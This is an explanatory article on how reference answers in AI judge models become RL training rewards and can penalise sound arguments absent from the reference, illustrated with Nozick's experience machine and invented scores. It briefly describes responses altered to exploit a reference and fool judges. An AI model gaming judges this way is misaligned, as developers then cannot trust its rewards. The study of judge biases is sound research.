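# Reference answers in AI judging and the penalty on novel arguments

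## How a judge's score becomes a training reward

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers first train them on very large collections of writing and then adjust them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number that training tries to increase is called the reward. In arithmetic, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one. No such program exists for philosophy essays, so developers commonly use a second language model, the judge model, to read each response and return a score or a verdict. They often also give the judge a reference answer, which is an example of a correct or good response.

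A response can resemble the reference but be badly reasoned, or be well reasoned but use an argument the reference lacks. If judges give the second kind lower scores, training will teach the policy to avoid it, even if no one intended that.

### The training loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, which differed because it picks its words partly at random. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all 16. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then adjusted the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeated with new prompts.

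GRPO compares responses within a group, so the absolute score matters little. A response that scores 0.6 becomes more likely if the others average 0.4 and less likely if they average 0.8. Its distance from the group average is its group-relative advantage. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight responses to one prompt, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Their average is 0.675, so training would make the 0.6 response slightly less likely, although the judge rated it nearly as good as the best. Small deductions therefore matter if they repeatedly fall on the same kind of response. The policy receives only the score, without the judge's reason for a deduction.

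### What a rule can check

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training recipe of roughly 100,000 prompts that combines rule-based and judge-based scoring. For a mathematics problem, a program standardized the notation of the final answer, compared it with the stored answer using algebra software, and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program ran tests. For general chat, the judge model Qwen3 32B returned a score anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge had a reference answer to compare with the response for only some of the chat prompts.

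Rule-based checkers also make mistakes. For example, a string-matching program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. Still, anyone who doubts such a rejection can show it was wrong by doing the calculation.

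This mostly isn't possible in philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conceptual question" as one that has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of settling it, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. The question of whether a fast algorithm for factoring whole numbers exists doesn't qualify, because a proof would settle it, even if that proof were very hard to find. A program could compare the conclusion of an essay on free will with a stored one, but a poor essay can reach the stored conclusion as easily as a good one.

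The difficulty also arises outside philosophy. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), programs cannot verify correctness in the vast majority of real-world tasks, and developers have used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that the judge uses to score a response. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using the reference answer as a guide. A reference answer can therefore affect the reward even when the judge never sees it.

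Developers have good reason to use references. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on different kinds of judge scores and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on a judge's unaided ratings scored 23.9%, while the one whose judge compared each response with a reference scored 31.7%. Policies trained with rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics were written from references and 32.0% when they were not. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The judges' agreement with human preferences rose from 73.7% under their best prompt without a reference to 79.1% under a prompt that supplied one and explained how to use it. The references came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, so they probably helped partly by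 supplying knowledge the judges lacked.

The same prompt also includes the instruction that content which "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output should be discouraged". This is sensible for much of what Shi and colleagues tested, such as summaries and short replies to instructions, where additions are often padding. But a judge that followed it when grading a philosophical essay would count an original argument as a fault.

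### Two kinds of judging error

A judge makes a false rejection when it marks a sound or correct response wrong or scores it low, and a false acceptance when it marks an unsound or incorrect response right or scores it high. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

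Judges can also err towards strictness. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a check of 624 answers to factual questions in which reference-based judging produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones. Most of the strict errors occurred where the reference was incomplete. An answer judged to match the reference was nearly always correct, but failing to match was much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong. This second finding is closer to the case of a sound argument missing from a reference, although a missing fact is easier to look up than a missing argument.

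Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely to affect any correct response. A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Rejecting an argument because it is absent from the reference would be a systematic error.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, use the term "solution fixation bias" for judges' tendency to fixate on the reference and penalise valid solutions that differ from it. Their experiments mostly measure the opposite error, undeserved credit for resembling the reference. They altered weak or flawed responses to exploit the reference and counted how often the judge was fooled. On unaltered responses, references raised accuracy, with DeepSeek-V3 improving from 69.2% to 74.0%. On altered responses,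 giving DeepSeek-V3 a reference lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points.

### An example: the experience machine

One example is the question "Does Nozick's experience machine refute hedonism?" In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that can give a person any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In his 1989 version, the person enters for life and forgets having done so. The target is hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is true, one should apparently plug in. Most people say they would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a 2014 survey by Dan Weijers in which 84% of participants were averse to it.

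Suppose a developer gives the judge a one-paragraph reference. It describes the experience machine, notes that most people would refuse to enter it, and concludes that hedonism is false, because the best explanation of the refusals is that contact with reality is good in itself. This is the standard position, meaning one already in the reference or the literature it summarises. The judge then has three responses to score.

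Response A gives that argument correctly. It presents the step from what people value to what is valuable as an inference to the best explanation, which other explanations could weaken.

Response B argues that the machine does not refute hedonism by itself. The refusals count as evidence only if people are judging the case as Nozick described it, and many are not. In Weijers's survey, 34% of those who refused rejected some part of the set-up, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Those answers are weak evidence about whether reality matters in itself, so the headline figure overstates the support for the inference. B's conclusion is modest and its reasoning is sound, but nothing in the reference corresponds to it.

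Response C repeats the reference's points about the machine, the refusals and the value of reality in the reference's terms, then concludes that hedonism must be false because most reasonable people value reality. That inference fails because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people also value wealth, and this doesn't show that people who don't value it are mistaken.

| Response | Argument | Experts' rating (invented) | Judge's score with the reference (invented) |
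|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard argument, stated correctly | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | Sound argument absent from the reference | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | Standard points, invalid inference | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With the judge's scores, the group average is 0.7, and training would make A more likely, B less likely, and C about as likely as before. With the experts' ratings, the average is about 0.63, and training would make A and B more likely and C much less likely.

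A novel argument here means one absent from the reference. B's argument is not new to philosophy, but a reference written in good faith could easily have omitted it. Weijers listed 28 scholars who had written that the machine successfully refutes hedonism or similar theories, and Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, still described it as conventional wisdom that the thought experiment "neatly disposes of hedonism". The experimental work behind B's argument appeared mostly in the 2010s. Such a reference might lack other arguments too. For example, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog objects that the machine also applies to non-hedonist theories, and that it is hard to see why being in the real world matters.

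### The novelty penalty

The novelty penalty is the score that a response loses because its argument is absent from the reference, compared with an equally good response whose argument is present. Let S be the judge's score and q the quality of a response as independent experts rate it. Then

$$\text{novelty penalty} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{argument in reference},\, q] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{argument absent},\, q]$$

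where E stands for the average over many responses and over repeated runs of the judge, which may score the same text differently each time. In the invented figures above, A and B have the same quality and the penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A value of zero would mean that the judge treats the two kinds of argument alike.

The experts have to rate the responses without seeing the reference, or their ratings may be biased in the same way as the judge's. They also have to agree reasonably well. This may be possible even in philosophy, because Cooper and colleagues argue that people agree more readily on how good an argument is than on which conclusion is true. In one example from their dataset, four raters scored a critique of approval voting between 0.27 and 0.35 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two responses should also match in length and style, because judges favour texts that look like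 the reference. Li and colleagues call this effect format bias, and it could be mistaken for a penalty on the argument.

A low score for a bad new argument is not part of the penalty. Most new arguments in philosophy are probably bad, so a judge that gave most of them low scores could be scoring them correctly. If B had relied on a misreading of Nozick, the experts would have rated it lower, and the right comparison would have been with an equally weak version of the standard argument.

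Separately, an earlier score can pull a judge's rating toward it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note presenting the text as a revision that had earlier received a certain score, chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average rating by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and had no clear effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The texts were the same with and without the note, so their arguments cannot explain the drop. Similarly, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when a reference carried a mark between 1 and 4, judges tended to give the response a similar mark. Such a number would distort the measured difference between A and B if it accompanied only one of them, but its effect should largely cancel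 out if it accompanied both.

Nobody appears to have measured the penalty for philosophical arguments by holding quality fixed and varying only the match with a reference. The closest measurements come from mathematics, question answering and law.

### Why it matters for AI-assisted philosophy

A preference for the standard position does little harm in many uses. For example, response A is usually a good answer for a student who asks about the experience machine. The preference is a greater concern for researchers who want AI systems to contribute to philosophy and to work on the risks of AI, where restating known arguments is of limited use.

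In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and argues that AI systems will have to do a great deal of it. Manipulation is one of his main examples. A system that could predict human reactions far better than any person can would constantly face choices about influence that existing discussions of manipulation do not cover, and it might not be able to explain those choices to a human who could decide for it. No reference written in advance would contain the arguments it needed. Carlsmith also notes that philosophy, and ethics especially, never receives empirical feedback. We can observe where a consensus forms without learning whether it is right, which is a reason not to treat a summary of accepted views as an answer key.

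He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of good philosophy and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. A novelty penalty would affect that disposition, since a policy able to produce B's argument could learn to give A's instead.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, which presents a combined score from three benchmarks, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or proof. Much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI can't be verified in these ways and has to rest on argument. The researchers hope that AI systems will help people understand their situation and plan ahead, and they want that help to arrive early relative to dangerous capabilities. Better feedback on arguments is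 one way to bring it forward. A reference answer is among the easiest forms of feedback to provide, so it is important to know how it affects the scores of arguments its author did not think of.

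## Four ways a reference answer enters the reward

Developers turn a reference answer into a reward in four main ways. A judge can compare each response with the reference, or a language model can rewrite the reference as a rubric for grading responses. The training program can also measure the probability the policy assigns to the reference text, or count the features a response shares with it. A sound argument missing from the reference can lose points under all four methods, but at a different step in each.

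### Direct comparison

Gunjal and colleagues call their version of direct comparison Reference-Likert. The judge receives a question q, a response x and a reference x*, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. A program then rescales that number to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{ref}}(q, x) = \text{Norm}(\text{LikertScore}(q, x, x^*))$$

Under the prompt, the judge rates a response "based on how well it compares to the reference response", and accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness are listed as factors to consider. The response doesn't have to repeat the reference's points. A judge could therefore give response B in the experience-machine example a high score because its argument is as good as the reference's. But a judge that took "completeness" to mean coverage of the reference would give B a low score, since B leaves out the reference's argument that contact with reality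 is good in itself. If B received a 5, a developer couldn't tell from the number whether the judge had found a fault in B's argument or had only noticed that the standard one was missing.

On HealthBench, the policy trained this way did better than one whose judge had no reference, but worse than one trained on rubrics written from references. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as the reference-based ones (34.8% against 35.9%), while a model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%. The reference added 7.8 points when the judge gave an overall score and 3.9 when it used a rubric, so a rubric seems to supply part of what the reference would otherwise provide. These results are weak evidence about novel arguments, because HealthBench checks responses for points that physicians expected, and a policy that had stopped producing unexpected points would probably score almost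 as well.

### Rubrics written from a reference

With a rubric, the reference does its work before training, when a language model turns it into criteria. The judge usually sees only those. Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(q, x) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(q, x)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

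A sound argument can then lose points even when the judge makes no mistake, because the criterion itself is flawed. If one criterion is "concludes that hedonism is false", for example, the judge is right to mark B as failing it.

In one of Gunjal's medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. In the rubric, recommending "about 150 mEq" became an essential criterion with roughly a fifth of the total weight. A response that argued for a different starting dose would fail that criterion, however good its reasons. Yet the prompt for writing these rubrics describes the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive" and only as guidance.

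Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum. The judge has some freedom not to lower the score for a missing item, although its instructions are to give a lower score when a response violates several.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. In their prompt, they describe the reference as "authoritative context, not content to be copied" and ask for criteria covering "every requirement necessary to recreate the strengths of the [Reference Answer]". A model could respond with the criterion "answers the strongest objection to its own conclusion", which an essay like B could meet. But they also forbid generic criteria and ask for ones specific to the question and the reference, so the model is more likely to write "states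 that contact with reality is good in itself".

Li, Zhao and colleagues recognise that a rubric from a single model may not credit valid responses that look different. They therefore merge rubrics from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, combining two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. This step raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 63.8 to 65.0. It would help less with rival arguments. The reward is a sum, so a second argument becomes another item to include rather than an alternative to the first. If one of the merged rubrics contained B's argument, B would gain the points for it but still lose those for the standard argument, and A would now lose points for omitting B's.

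Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, encountered the problem while developing a method of writing rubrics. They tried a step in which one model compared a response with an expert's answer and listed the response's flaws, and another turned those flaws into criteria. The new criteria tended to overfit to the expert's answer, "treating its particular details or solution choices as requirements", and so risked penalising valid alternatives. They don't report how often this happened. Their final method omits this step, instructs the model to avoid criteria tied to one solution, and prunes criteria that turn out to be misleading.

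They also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on its expert-written rubrics. One expert's answer apparently omits much of what other experts look for, so it may not cover everything they would accept.

### Rubrics written from the policy's own answers

A developer without a reference answer can have models produce one. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) had the policy answer each question eight times. A frozen copy of the original model merged the eight responses into one answer and wrote five or more yes-or-no criteria from it. GPT-4o then checked each response against the criteria, and the response's reward was the fraction of criteria it met.

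This raised the HealthBench score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.29 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 it reached with physicians' rubrics. When GPT-4o instead judged whether each response was equivalent to the merged answer, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Two long answers are rarely equivalent, so this reward probably gave the policy very little to learn from.

B's argument could be lost when the essays are merged. Suppose seven of the eight essays give the standard argument and one gives B's. The merging prompt includes the instructions to "identify common themes" and to "preserve all key insights", so B's argument might remain as a sentence near the end. Even then, probably only one or two criteria would be based on it, and most of the others would be based on the standard argument.

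Merging can do better than majority voting. On competition mathematics, the merged answer differed from the most common answer on 5% to 7% of questions, and it was right in more than 80% of those cases. The merging model can recheck a calculation, but it has no similar way to settle a disagreement about hedonism. Jayalath and colleagues also found that the policy stopped improving once its responses to a question became similar, because the merged answer then added little to any of them.

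### The experience machine on a ten-point rubric

Suppose a model writes the following rubric from the one-paragraph reference on Nozick. The "standard reply" is the reference's explanation of why people refuse to enter the machine, which is that contact with reality is good in itself.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines hedonism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes the machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
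| States the standard conclusion | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives the standard reply | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasons validly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

C covers everything in the reference and loses only the three points allotted to valid reasoning. B reasons validly but loses five points for omitting the standard conclusion and reply. C's flawed restatement therefore scores higher than B's sound new argument, even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly.

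B and C both earn the points for the definition and the description, so those don't affect their order. B comes out ahead only if valid reasoning carries more weight than the standard conclusion and the standard reply together. With one point each for the definition and the description, eight points remain to divide:

| Standard conclusion | Standard reply | Valid reasoning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
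| 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

B overtakes C when valid reasoning is worth five points. A still leads B by three points, although the invented experts rated them equally. A's lead always equals the combined weight of the two standard items, so the novelty penalty disappears only when both weights are zero.

These totals also assume the judge notices C's bad inference. Suppose valid reasoning is worth five points and the judge misses the mistake in a fraction p of cases. C's average score is then 5 + 5p, so B's 7 is higher only if p is below 0.4. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with human experts on more than 3,400 judgments of whether a response met a criterion. Agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tasks came from professional fields such as finance and physics, and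 it may be harder to judge whether an inference in a philosophy essay is valid.

Common practice in writing rubrics also favours C. In Gunjal and colleagues' prompt for science questions, critical facts are "essential", key reasoning is "important", and a required conclusion gets its own essential criterion. Their fixed sum weights essential items at 1.0 and important ones at 0.7, so stating the standard conclusion would earn more than reasoning validly. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend leaving out criteria too subjective or complex for a simple judge to grade reliably, which could easily exclude "reasons validly".

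However, their method of refining rubrics raised the share of criteria about reasoning by 33% to 45% on every benchmark they examined. This would help B if the criteria measured the quality of the reasoning, but not if they required a particular line of reasoning.

### The probability of the reference text

A reference can also enter the reward without a judge. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A program can therefore calculate how likely a model is to write any given text.

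Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning z about a question q. The program then appends the reference answer y* and calculates π(y* | q, z), the probability that the policy would have written y* after that reasoning.

The justification starts from an ordinary checker that gives 1 to an answer identical to the reference and 0 to any other. Averaged over all the answers y that the policy might write after the same reasoning, the checker's reward is

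$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid q, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid q, z)$$

where **1**[y = y*] is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. VeriFree thus gives the same average reward as the checker, with less random variation because the program doesn't have to sample an answer. But being identical to the reference is the same as being correct only if the question has one correct answer that can be written in one way. Zhou and colleagues report that a single reference still gives a useful signal when several answers are valid. Their benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, consist of questions with definite answers.

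On an essay question, however, reasoning that leads to B's conclusion makes a paragraph ending in "hedonism is false" less probable, so it earns less than reasoning that leads to A or C. Under VeriFree, the policy doesn't write its own final answer during training. No judge reads B's argument, so its quality can't make up for the mismatch.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of individual tokens instead of multiplying them. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can change it greatly. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. With averages as the reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored a mean of 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4% with VeriFree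 and 52.0% with a method that used a specially trained judge.

Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to synonyms, but it doesn't help an argument that differs from the reference. Yu and colleagues observe that rewards are high when the policy's answer is similar in meaning to the reference and low otherwise. They consider this a strength of the method, which it is for questions with one right answer, but for B it would penalize novelty.

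RLPR also subtracts the reference's score without any reasoning, and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the average token probability of the Nozick paragraph is 0.40 with no reasoning, 0.55 after A's reasoning and 0.37 after B's. A would earn 0.15 and B would earn zero, as would irrelevant text that left the probability unchanged.

Long references also create a numerical problem. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole text is about 10⁻³⁰. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the policy learns almost nothing from VeriFree's reward in such cases, and examines the logarithm of the probability as an alternative. Here the logarithm is about −69, or −0.69 per token, which a training program can easily use. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses a log-probability, because a checker's right-or-wrong verdict doesn't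 separate better attempts from worse ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, NOVER, which ranks a group's responses by how well their reasoning predicts the reference. Ranking discards the size of the differences, so B could receive the lowest reward even if it were only very slightly worse than the others.

These changes make it more practical to use a whole paragraph or essay as the reference, but they still reward the policy for predicting that text. Evidence on long answers is limited. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, note that the experiments with VeriFree and RLPR used answers of about ten words. They trained a small Qwen model with RLPR's reward on 10,000 open-ended prompts, and it averaged 27.5 on five benchmarks. The same model averaged 28.8 when trained with a reward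 model, a separate model that has learned to score responses from examples of people's preferences.

### Overlap in content and style

Jiang and colleagues propose a different method, RLVRR, which averaged 31.1 in the same test. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a response should address and picks out keywords for each from the reference. The keywords have at most two words each and make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds the keywords in each response and compares their order with the order in the reference. For M key points, the content reward is

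$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m))}{\max(\text{len}(K_z^m), \text{len}(K_y^m))}$$

where K_z^m and K_y^m are the sequences of keywords for point m in the reference and the response. LCS is the longest sequence that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A second reward comes from short programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the two.

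Suppose one key point is why the refusals count against hedonism, and its keywords are "refuse", "reality" and "intrinsic value", in that order. C uses all three in order and scores 1 on this point, despite its bad inference. An essay that denied that the refusals show reality to have intrinsic value would also score 1, because the program matches words without checking what the essay claims. B discusses only the refusals and scores 1/3 because it leaves out the standard argument. It could recover the lost points by summarising that argument before rejecting it.

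Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt and kept the best match for each key point. This is more forgiving than merging rubrics, because a response needs to match only one of the three references on each point. The gain was small, from 30.7 with one reference to 31.1 with three. The extra references mainly allow for different phrasing, since each response still has to address the same key points.

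They also tested whether training on references makes a policy's responses more alike. They sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a response shares with the others. Lower values mean more varied wording. RLVRR scored 24.0, and the policy trained with a reward model scored 23.9. This is reasonable evidence that RLVRR doesn't make wording more uniform than training with a reward model does.

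Low overlap in word sequences isn't evidence that the responses take varied positions. Five essays could all give Nozick's argument but use different examples, such as writing a poem, a friendship or climbing a mountain, and they would share few word sequences. Conversely, "the machine refutes hedonism" and "the machine does not refute hedonism" use nearly the same words for opposite conclusions. Another of Jiang's measurements suggests that content can move towards the reference while wording still varies. On prompts not used in training, RLVRR's responses were slightly closer in meaning to the references than those of a model trained to reproduce the references word for word (0.78 against 0.76 on a similarity scale). Measuring variety of position would require identifying each response's conclusion and main argument and counting how many different ones appear.

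## How a judge weighs the reference against its own knowledge

A judge model scores a response using what it learned in training and what the developer puts in the prompt. If a reference answer fills a gap in the judge's knowledge, the scores usually become more accurate. If the reference conflicts with that knowledge, the score depends on which one the judge follows, and judges differ widely in this.

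### What judges gain from a reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges depend on their own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a worked answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of cases where the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

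Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions a judge had got right from those it had got wrong. They measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These are the results when the judge graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Human reference | Judge had answered incorrectly: no reference | Human reference |
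|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. A human-written reference largely repaired this. It could even make a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, more reliable than GPT-4o without one. (Kappa also depends on what share of the responses is correct, so it is safer to compare the columns within each group than across the two groups.)

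Asking the judge to write its own reference was no substitute. In a second test, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its agreement was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its agreement was 0.16, compared with 0.30 without a reference.

Stronger judges still need references for questions that go beyond what they know. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what median efficiency a certain group of devices had. A program had computed the right answers from 45,441 experimental records. The judge's kappa was 0.982 with the right answer in the prompt and 0.557 without it. Giving the judge up to eight passages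 from the scientific literature instead raised kappa only to 0.576, because a few passages can't establish a median over hundreds of devices.

Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers without the reference and 2.3% with it, so removing a reference doesn't always protect correct answers from rejection. But each of these questions had one computed answer, so a correct response could hardly differ from the reference the way response B does in the experience-machine example.

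Weaker judges mostly erred by being too lenient. In the solar-cell test, Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers without the reference and 17.0% with it. Without the reference, it also ranked the worst of the six systems as the best. That system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in experiments in three languages. They first checked what the judge models knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference and where it appeared. Without the reference, the judges tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that was the largest effect they found and not a typical one. In a sample that people also marked, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts.

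Generous scores are also a poor basis for training. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test of 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. Without a reference, their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. When all the scores in a GRPO group are high, much of the difference between them may be noise. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on its own judgments without a reference fails because a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not track whether the answer is correct.

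### Wrong references and partial ones

These gains depend on the reference being correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by editing the human references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong final answer. They also tried references taken at random from other questions, and references by GPT-4o that people had checked. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement with the human markers was as follows:

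| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Irrelevant references did no harm overall, but references that were on topic and wrong were much worse than none, leading judges to reject many correct responses. Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench references, and 15 of them were either incorrect or reached the correct answer by invalid reasoning.

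The paragraph on Nozick in the experience-machine example is more like an edited reference than an irrelevant one. If B is right, the paragraph claims too much, but it is on topic and competently written, so a judge would have little reason to set it aside.

Judges sometimes accepted correct responses that contradicted a wrong reference. In a few cases, the judge identified the mistake in the reference and overruled it. Usually, though, the judge reasoned badly, for instance by stating that the response and the reference agreed when they did not. Accepting a response through bad reasoning does not show that the judge would recognise a sound argument missing from the reference.

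A correct reference can also mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in summaries of news articles. Showing the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain. The judge did no better with only the reference summary (balanced accuracy of 0.552) than with neither text (0.565), where 0.5 is chance. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

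This is probably because the judge counted some differences from the reference summary as errors, although two accurate summaries can select different facts. B's situation is closer to this than to a wrong figure in a finance question. Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem, since a theorem can have several valid proofs. Kumar and colleagues could compare the judge's complaints with errors that people had marked in the summaries, but there is no comparable record of which arguments about hedonism are sound.

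The same worry arose earlier about human graders of machine translation. A grader who compares a translation with a reference translation doesn't need to know the original language, so many more people can do the work. But most sentences can be translated well in several ways, and graders might prefer the version worded most like the reference. *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) reported that annotators were strongly biased by the reference they saw. *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) re-examined the issue and questioned that conclusion, so it remains unclear whether human graders have this bias.

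### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how closely judges follow a reference by giving them false ones. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For example, they changed the reference for "Who played the Elephant Man in the film?" from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson. They also prepared two full-sentence answers, one naming each actor. The judge graded each answer against each reference.

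The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it agreed with whatever reference the judge was given. Under the false reference, the judge should accept the answer "Dwayne Johnson" and reject "John Hurt". Facts change, and a developer may need a judge to follow a reference that is newer than its training data. People who grade short answers often follow a similar rule. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders were told to mark an answer correct if it meant the same as a reference answer, and to allow extra information as long as it wasn't wrong.

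Let m be the share of matching answers that a judge accepts and n the share of non-matching answers that it rejects. Its accuracy under a set of references is the average of the two, and the effect of the false references is the fall in that accuracy:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{m + n}{2}, \qquad \text{gap} = \text{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

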